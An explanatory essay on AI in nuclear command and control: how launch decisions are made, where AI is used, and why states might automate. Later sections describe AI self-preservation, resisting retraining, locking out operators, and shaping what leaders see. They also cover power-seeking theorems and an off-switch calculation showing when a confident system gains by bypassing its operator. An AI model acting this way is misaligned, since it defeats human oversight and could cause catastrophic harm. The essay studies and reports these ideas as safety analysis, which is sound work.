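# Could AI in nuclear command and control come to treat humans as threats?

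## The concern, and how nuclear command and control works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to nuclear forces. Militaries have relied on computers in NC3 since early in the Cold War, and several are now considering where to use artificial intelligence (AI). Some people fear that an AI system in NC3 might come to treat humans, including its own operators, as threats and might act on that, in the worst case by causing a nuclear strike.

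Novelists and film-makers raised this concern long before officials did. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer that nobody can switch off. The computer links up with a Soviet counterpart and launches missiles when the two governments cut the connection. In the film *WarGames* (1983), the military automates missile launch after a test in which too many officers refuse to turn their keys. A teenager then breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, which the computer goes on playing with the real arsenal. The clearest example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network comes to regard all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and starts a nuclear war to wipe them out.

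The idea reached government papers only recently. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI* that he proposed in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use. He says Defense Department colleagues found this odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. That same year the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended a public affirmation that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. The Biden administration put a version of it into its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and other nuclear powers have since made similar statements. Much of the present debate concerns what such statements require in practice, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle into operational safeguards. The films still come up in these discussions,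 and Pranay Vaddi, once the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, mentioned Skynet (the network in *The Terminator*) and *WarGames* unprompted in the ChinaTalk interview. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of thirty specialists, where some participants worried about autonomous agents taking over the system and someone raised the opposite possibility, that an agent might take over and prevent a launch.

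### From a satellite to a launch crew

Whether any of this could happen depends on how an order to use nuclear weapons comes about. The American process is the best documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it nearly from start to finish. Some estimate that the process relies on 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

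Missile warning begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Their data pass through ground stations to NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian warning command; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess the signal and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radar, because whatever causes a false reading on an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause the same one on radar. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Waiting for radar confirmation takes time, because the radars reach about 3,000 miles and detect an intercontinental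 missile only about ten minutes after launch.

If confidence is high, or other intelligence supports the warning, officers open a conference and bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president. In an apparent mass surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options. The president alone then decides. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the president needs no agreement from the generals or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. A military aide, always nearby, carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The president may pick one of these plans, ask planners for something else if there is time, or wait.

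The president then gives the order, proving his identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". This code cannot launch missiles, although people often call it "the nuclear codes". The Pentagon command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles. This could take as little as a minute.

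Crews in the field open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Silo-based missiles are launched by a vote among two-officer crews, with five crews for each squadron of fifty missiles. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, aircraft can take over, and one type can launch the silo missiles itself.

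People are involved at each of these steps, but they do different jobs. The warning teams judge whether an attack is real, and the president decides how to respond. The crews check that an order is genuine, but nobody asks them to judge whether the warning behind it was accurate.

Debates about AI describe the human role in such a process in terms borrowed from autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the standard definitions, which date from a 2012 Defense Department text. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot engage a target until a person has selected it and authorised the attack. A human is "on the loop" when a person can stop the system but it otherwise proceeds without human approval. A human is "out of the loop" when the system runs with no one in either role.

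### Always and never

NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. A weapon must "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President", in the words of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear accidents, says it is impossible for military commands to meet both demands.

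Engineers have set numerical limits for the "never". Before a warhead receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million. Each modern firing set has two stronglinks, which are in effect electrical combination locks that open only to a particular pattern of long and short pulses. The weapon does not store the pattern for the stronglink that registers human intent, so a person has to enter it. A two-person rule also forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. For the "always", Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every action needed to commit the weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes this measure from a document released under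 freedom of information law.

These figures leave out the error that matters most here, which is a valid launch order given in response to a false alarm. The locks in the warhead will not stop such an order. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. It had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway, and staff at the radar station caught the mistake before NORAD told the president. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, recounts the case in an article for the journal *Survival*. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises the article in Russian.

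The "always" and "never" demands conflict because time is short. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages American weapons and the links that control them, detection, assessment, decision and launch must all happen within that time. Some analysts think this leaves the president less than ten minutes. Waiting for radar to confirm the satellite data serves the "never" demand but takes about a third of the 30-minute flight. If the president instead serves the "always" demand by deciding on satellite data alone, nobody would catch a false alarm like the one in 1960. With hypersonic weapons, Orlando puts the window at as little as three minutes in some cases, and notes that the time pressure has led some experts to propose an AI-based system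 of automatic retaliation, similar to the Soviet Perimeter system.

The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that prompt launch is optional and a president can wait for more information. On this view, submarines at sea might survive a first strike, and even in the present security environment a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. In a slower crisis, leaders may have days to decide. That seems right, and it means that time pressure is greatest in one scenario, a large surprise attack, which is unfortunately also where handing work to a fast machine looks most attractive.

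### What kind of machine?

"AI" covers very different kinds of software, and the concern differs for each. The oldest kind is rule-based software, which follows if/then statements that programmers write. The Federation of American Scientists counts this as AI and reports that the United States already uses it to combine early-warning data. A rule-based program can treat its operators as threats only if somebody wrote a rule with that effect, on purpose or by mistake.

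A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing in 2024 to sort real missile tracks from false ones by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such a program may fail in ways its designers did not foresee, especially when conditions no longer resemble its training data. It can misclassify a satellite as a missile, but it has no category for the officer reading its screen, so it cannot come to treat her as a threat.

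Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a less simple case. They are trained mainly on text and answer prompts in words. That text is full of people, quarrels, wars and rebellious computers, so a language model can describe its operator as an adversary, or describe its own replacement. If it has no tools, it can do harm only through a reader who believes what it writes.

An AI agent removes that restriction, and the full concern is mostly about agents. An agent is a system, often built on a language model, that plans and takes several actions to complete a task. Agents sometimes "game" their goals, following an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, argues that agents would pose enormous risks to nuclear operations because they can act without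 direct human intervention and their behaviour is hard to predict. He adds that directing an advanced agent towards a task will be far easier than enforcing what it must not do.

### What "treating humans as threats" could mean

The phrase is ambiguous, and arguments about it often slide from one meaning to another.

Treating humans as threats sometimes means that a system wrongly classifies people as hostile. A threat classifier, a program that labels signals, objects or people as threats or non-threats, might mistake a routine exercise for preparation for an attack. The designers chose these labels and intended the program to apply them, but it applies them inaccurately. Better data or sensors may fix the problem.

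A system might instead treat its operators as obstacles to a task. Suppose an agent has the job of keeping a satellite link open, and a technician closes the link every week for maintenance. If the agent chooses its actions only to maximize the minutes the link is up, it has a reason to lock the technician out. It need not classify the technician as hostile to do so. The computer in *WarGames* is of this type, since it is trying to finish a game and has no hostility toward anyone.

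Or the system may treat people as a danger to its own operation, since they can switch it off, retrain it or replace it. *The Terminator* made this meaning famous. Researchers use the term "self-preservation" for behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged, without implying that the system is conscious or has feelings such as fear. Self-preservation can grow out of the obstacle case, because a system can't finish its tasks if someone switches it off.

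Evidence for one meaning of "treating humans as threats" may be of little use for another. For example, we can't learn about self-preservation from a radar that mistakes the Moon for missiles, or estimate how often radar software errs from a laboratory test in which a chatbot resists replacement.

Whichever meaning is in play, the concern needs four things to be true of the same system at the same time:

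1. It has a role with consequences, so that its outputs or actions can change what leaders believe or what forces do.
2. It represents humans as threats in at least one of these senses.
3. It has a disposition to act on that representation.
4. There is a way past human authorisation, and past the system's own limits.

Software that forecasts when a truck will need new brakes does not meet the first condition, whatever it represents. A language model that writes an alarming paragraph about its operators may meet the second, but whether it meets the third is unknown until somebody gives it the means to act and watches what it does. An agent might meet the last condition in two ways. It might send crews an order that passes their checks, for which it would need the codes. Or, without the codes, it might shape the information that reaches the president so that the president gives a genuine order.

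The concern requires all four conditions to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. For illustration, if each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But they are probably not independent. For example, a government that gives a capable agent wide access to its networks both enlarges the agent's role and creates ways around authorisation.

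### A different worry, with more behind it

Most specialists who write about AI and nuclear weapons fear that errors in AI systems, or the speed of those systems, will make war between states more likely. This could happen without an AI treating humans as threats. Shanahan describes a mistake in one model spreading through connected systems until it distorts the information leaders receive. People may fail to catch it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The model may sit in an ordinary intelligence system outside NC3, and the leaders may not know that AI contributed to their briefing. He also fears software good enough to find submarines and mobile launchers, because a state that expects to lose its means of retaliation has a reason to strike first. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is about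 a related danger, the use of AI to predict launches and disable weapons beforehand, so that escalation starts before any missile is launched.

McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to help greatly with detection and early warning, giving a president earlier and better information and more time to think. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before.

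The worry about war between states is based on things that have already happened. There have been false alarms, and many studies document people following machines against the evidence of their own eyes. Much more would have to be shown to support the fear that a system would turn on people. The two concerns overlap when a system wrongly labels people as hostile, because that error could start a war and could also loosely be described as a machine turning on humanity. A false alarm is good evidence of the risk of war, but it is almost no evidence that a system would turn on people.

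## What AI does in nuclear command today, and what could give it more authority

An AI system can do nuclear harm only if somebody has given it a consequential role. Governments publish little about where they use AI in NC3, and most of what they publish is American. This material shows roughly where AI is used and where officials want to use it next, but it contains much less information about how far officers rely on the output.

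### In use and on order

American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, according to Agahi. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results and judge whether there is a threat. Machine learning is at an earlier stage. Besides the Northrop Grumman program for weeding out false tracks, Agahi discusses two possible uses. AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or search sensor readings for patterns that suggest a faulty instrument, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. Both would help an operator decide whether a missile has been launched. Deciding what the launch means also takes knowledge of the political and military situation, which Agahi thinks AI systems may lack.

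In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, requested bids for software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, 2026). The software would have to do this within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each result must come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data. The software would display its results to people and also send them to other machines through a direct link that could "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

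Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in the context of missile defence, where crews with too few interceptors must quickly decide what to shoot at. Bids were due on 24 September, so the project is still a plan, and it concerns missile threats in general rather than NC3. But missile defence and NC3 are hard to separate. The Congressional Research Service points out that they share some parts, such as the radars that warn of missiles and track them.

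AI also helps protect NC3 against hackers. This need is growing as the military replaces analogue equipment with digital equipment, which is faster but gives intruders more ways in. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 between 2025 and 2034, so engineers are now deciding what the next system will look like.

The commanders of US nuclear forces praise AI but rarely say where in NC3 they would use it. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks including sensing, planning and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. He added that the military should shape AI so that it preserves human judgment. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports another speech in which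 Correll listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems among current tasks, but the list did not make clear whether AI would be integrated into NC3 itself.

### A back seat, or already inside?

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote a much-cited 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, said in a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that putting AI into nuclear operations is one of many Pentagon concerns and is "clearly taking a back seat" for now. They said work on it continues, and gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example. But the Pentagon is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

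In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, listing intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She writes that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks.

Scharre and Depp list most of the same uses of AI as Williams, but as Pentagon work outside nuclear operations. They disagree with her less about the facts than about which uses belong to the nuclear problem. Williams includes intelligence tools because they can affect how leaders detect threats and read an adversary's intentions in a crisis. Her evidence that these tools are in use comes from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Scharre and Depp are probably right about the Pentagon's priorities, and Williams and Shanahan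 are right to worry about ordinary intelligence systems outside NC3.

The Pentagon's plans for its networks strengthen her point. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a programme to connect the sensors and forces of all the US services and their allies, so that data from any of them can reach whoever needs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) counts alignment with CJADC2 among the challenges for NC3 modernisation, and argues that the new NC3 must integrate AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that defense officials have discussed joining nuclear and conventional command systems and want to use commercial technology in NC3. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said that superiority in IT and AI "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", though he also wanted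 a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

Suppose the air force buys a machine-learning program that labels aircraft and missile tracks for conventional war, and puts its output on the joint network. A nuclear warning team that draws on the network will then see those labels, so the program will have some influence on nuclear warning even though nobody approved it for that purpose. The government can still say truthfully that it bought no AI for NC3. It is unclear how much data will cross between the conventional and nuclear systems, or whether a warning officer will be able to tell which reports came from software.

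### Why a state might automate more

So far as anyone outside government can tell, then, AI's role in NC3 is modest. Several pressures could enlarge it.

Lack of time is the most obvious thing that could give AI more authority in nuclear command. AI contributes to this lack of time by helping new weapons steer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that hypersonic glide weapons fly little faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but can manoeuvre around sensors and defences and so get much closer before anyone notices them.

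When warning of an attack is short, faster detection and assessment would leave the president more time to think, as McGuire hopes. Letting a machine make the launch decision would save only the minutes in which the president hears the options and chooses, so it would remove the human decision. Short warning is therefore a good reason to use AI in early warning but a poor reason to give it launch authority, at least for a state whose weapons can survive an attack.

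A second pressure is the fear of decapitation, meaning a first strike that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz put this first among the reasons a state might automate. The Soviet Union built its semi-automatic Perimeter system out of this fear, and Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need a similar system based on AI. But a leader who fears decapitation can also give officers launch authority in advance, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Some rulers trust their officers less than they trust a machine, and automation looks better than delegation mainly to them.

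*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes two more ways that conventional war could lead a state to automate its nuclear forces. If AI makes such wars faster, a government may fear that it will lose before it can react, and may automate as insurance. A state that is weaker than its enemy, or already losing on the battlefield, may turn to nuclear threats because it has little else to threaten with, and may automate in the hope that the enemy will take those threats more seriously.

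### Would anyone believe an automated threat?

Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out invites devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, has a good chance of winning. An automatic launch system might make a government's threats more believable in the same way. A computer takes the destruction of nuclear war into account only if somebody has programmed it to, so the enemy cannot count on it to back down.

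*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain, all describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores this warning. Some respondents read that the decision to launch remained under human control. Others read that Russia had announced that its AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

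The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public. In its automated version, respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this might exaggerate the difference, so they removed that sentence for the second experiment, in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, the MPs read both nuclear versions, in random order.

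Simply mentioning nuclear weapons made a large difference. In the first experiment, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, if NATO crossed the line, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation then added something to the explicit threat, but not always the same thing:

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
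|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Higher (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

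Only the first experiment, which used the strongest wording, found that automation made people both more convinced by the threat and more willing to give in to it. The second found only greater belief, and the third, on MPs, found only greater willingness to give in. The MPs' result is odd because they backed down more readily from a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The effect on MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

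In the first experiment, automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and disarmament, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to change all three. They therefore found little extra disadvantage to automating a threat that is already explicit. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, did have disadvantages compared with a vague warning, because they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

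These results make it somewhat more likely that a reckless government would see a benefit in automation, but they do not show that one would build the system. The respondents considered a single invented crisis in which they were the targets of the threat, and the text told them that the system was real. A real adversary would have to find that out for itself, and no state is likely to hand over its source code as proof. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this difficulty also encourages bluffing, since a state could get some of the benefit without the danger by falsely claiming to have automated its launch system. They call the effects modest and think most leaders are unlikely to take the extreme step of automating it.

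The machine in these experiments is also very different from an AI that turns against humanity. It follows a rule to launch if its sensors detect a NATO attack. The threat works best if the enemy is sure that attacking will trigger a launch and that holding back will not. A learned system that behaves unpredictably would provide less certainty than a few lines of ordinary code. A government that automates launch to make its threat credible would therefore create a terrible risk of accidental war, but it would have little reason to put an agent with its own goals in charge.

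### Why leaders might keep the decision

AI Frontiers makes the fullest case that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine. It argues mainly that leaders will not give up what would be the most important decision of their lives, because people who reach high office seldom lack confidence in their own judgment. A president who would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice is very unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. On this account, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control because neither would have considered anything else. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to give power away. In China, the authority to launch belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party.

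This argument is persuasive about peacetime, but the history doesn't fully fit it. Leaders who feared they might not live to use their launch authority have given it to officers, and the Soviet leadership went part of the way towards giving it to a machine. The power leaders have guarded is the power to decide while they are alive and in contact with their forces. A system that takes over only after their deaths takes away none of that power, so the argument does little to rule it out.

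Public opposition is the next obstacle. AI Frontiers argues that any elected leader who proposed to rebuild the command system around an AI would cause an outcry and might well lose office. It cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That figure concerns AI in general, and opposition to AI with nuclear weapons would surely be stronger. But the public can't stop a change it doesn't know about, and its opinion matters least in the closed states that have the most reason to fear decapitation.

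Nuclear planners also have much less use for AI in targeting than conventional forces do. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets, many of them moving, and AI helped to find them and check whether they had been destroyed. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets long in advance and do not expect to repeat the process week after week. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for projects that would use AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence of what the Chinese military mainly wants from AI, but weaker evidence that no such project exists, because a military would be unlikely to advertise one.

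Technical problems also stand in the way of giving AI more authority. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on. An enemy could also feed the system false inputs to cause or prevent a launch, and engineers have found it very hard to make learned systems resist such manipulation. These are strong objections to a learned system that assesses a whole crisis. They apply less to a simple trigger, which needs no training data, although an enemy might still deceive its sensors.

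Some states have a more basic reason not to automate retaliation, because their submarines would survive a first strike. They can wait, so they gain little from a machine that retaliates within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear states strengthen such forces, so that they have less reason to automate. This works only if the submarines stay hidden, which Shanahan fears AI may undermine, and if orders can still reach them when the leaders are dead. It also addresses only the defensive motive. A state that wants to frighten its neighbours into giving way could find an automated threat useful however many submarines it has.

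Given these arguments, a major nuclear power is unlikely to formally give an AI launch authority in the near future. The most likely exception is a state with a small arsenal, a ruler who distrusts his officers, and good reason to fear a first strike.

### Reliance that nobody decides on

The case against delegation concerns a decision that a leader can refuse to make, but staff can come to rely on AI gradually without anyone making that decision. An analyst starts to use a program because it saves time, the program is usually right, and after a few years the staff no longer do the work without it. The president keeps sole authority throughout.

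AI Frontiers partly anticipates this, and says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. That is no doubt true when the advice is labelled as an AI's, but a president has no independent view of what a satellite detected, and his judgment starts from what the briefers tell him. If software has filtered the reports and scored the threats before the briefing, he is relying on the software even if he follows only his own judgment. In her piece for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams similarly doubts that human control means much if the people in control depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has made events too fast for them to follow without it.

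Some of this dependence is intentional. Correll said the military must turn its demonstrations into capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without", GovCIO Media & Research reports. A commander who refuses to deploy without a tool will find it hard to set the tool aside when it seems to be wrong. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to issue alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. A unit using such software could start with an analyst checking every alert and later drop the check without buying anything new.

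RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British Foreign Office on non-nuclear command systems, also warns that over-reliance on automated tools may weaken professional judgment. It recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without the machine. Those skills are hard to maintain in nuclear warning, because people lose skills they do not use and real attacks are too rare to provide practice.

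A recent incident may show that AI can influence military decisions with little formal authority. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces came close to boarding it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in the article, said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet, so the details deserve caution. If they are right, a general-purpose chatbot with no role in any weapon system and no authority delegated by any leader nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

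So the argument that leaders guard their power is a fairly good answer to the fear of formal delegation, but it hardly addresses gradual reliance. Such reliance is dangerous mainly because of ordinary mistakes, as in the case of the ship. With AI agents the danger could go beyond mistakes, and Williams writes that governments are already embedding them in core functions. An agent that entered NC3 through gradual reliance would probably assist analysts or network engineers, with no launch authority but some influence over what their superiors see.

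## Why a system pursuing a goal might protect its own operation, and whether that would lead it to attack

An agent that assists analysts or network engineers has some influence over events, but influence gives it no reason to work against the people it assists. The best-known explanation of why it might do so starts from the fact that an agent cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal for almost any task, meaning that the agent pursues it only because it helps complete the task.

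### From a task to self-preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave in harmful ways. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. He expected almost all of them to then protect that function from changes. He also described drives for systems to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources.

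In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very capable system will have humane goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them. A summary of his argument by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, lists self-preservation and keeping one's goals unchanged first among these intermediate goals.

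The agent whose job is to keep a satellite link open would have reason to avoid being switched off under certain conditions. It must choose its actions by predicting their results and comparing how well those results serve its objective, which is the number of minutes the link stays up. Its predictions must include the possibility that an engineer will switch it off and that the link will then fail more often. It must also have a way to make the shutdown less likely, such as moving to another server, that loses less uptime than it saves. If all this holds, and nothing in its objective or restrictions counts against moving, then moving is the better plan. The agent handles the engineer's switch as it would handle a storm or a faulty antenna, because all three can reduce the time the link stays up.

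Suppose the engineers want to retrain the agent to save electricity, which would mean closing the link at night. The agent would keep running throughout, but the retrained version would do worse by the agent's present objective. The drive to protect its utility function therefore gives the agent a reason to resist retraining, in addition to its reason to resist shutdown.

The argument fails if any of these steps is wrong. If the engineers are replacing the agent with a better one that has the same objective, shutting down the old agent will keep the link up longer. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar exception, where the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take over. The designers may also have forbidden the agent to move between servers, and Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for that. So the argument describes a tendency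 that appears under certain conditions, and people mainly disagree about how often real systems will meet them.

### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize this reasoning mathematically. Some critics had objected that expecting machines to seek power projects human instincts onto them. In the theorem, a tendency to avoid shutdown follows from the structure of the environment and doesn't depend on human instincts.

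It concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

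Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards. They shuffle a reward function's values among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions make a given action optimal. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these shuffled versions.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which is permanent, or go to a junction where it can choose any of three other states and stay there for good. Give the four final states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to distribute these rewards, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run has to avoid shutdown. With 999 other final states and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one in a thousand of the possible distributions. Turner and colleagues make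 the same point with Pac-Man. "Game over" is a single state, while a living player can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including those that look nothing like the game's real score.

They also give a definition of power. The power of a state is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

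Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E means the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward at s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't control it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A state that gives the agent more options has more power. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

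The proof makes strong assumptions: the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and its policy is optimal. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. The proof also counts every shuffled reward function equally, including those that reward outcomes no designer would want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in many real tasks can see only part of their situation. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, though they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

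### When a system does better to wait for its operator

In the fork example, the agent gains nothing from the person at the switch. But an operator who stops a plan may have information that the system lacks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; announce the plan and wait, so that the human can stop it; or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the plan is good for her.

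If the human always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision. She will allow a good plan, which the robot would have carried out anyway, and stop a bad one. The robot therefore benefits from leaving its off switch alone as long as it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Real operators make mistakes, so the answer depends on the probability the system assigns to its plan being right. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan is worth +10 if right and −100 if wrong, and that being stopped is worth 0. The operator makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whether the plan is right or wrong.

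If the system is 90 per cent confident in its plan, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If it waits, there is an 81 per cent chance that the plan is right and the operator allows it, which contributes 8.1. There is a 1 per cent chance that the plan is wrong and the operator allows it anyway, which takes away 1. In all other cases the operator stops the plan and the result is 0, so waiting is worth 7.1. The same calculation for higher levels of confidence gives:

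| Confidence that the plan is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 8.81 |
| 99.9% | 9.89 | 8.98 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

Waiting for the operator is worthwhile until about 98.9 per cent of plans are good, because the operator mainly catches bad ones. Beyond that point, bad plans are so rare that the operator mostly hinders good ones.

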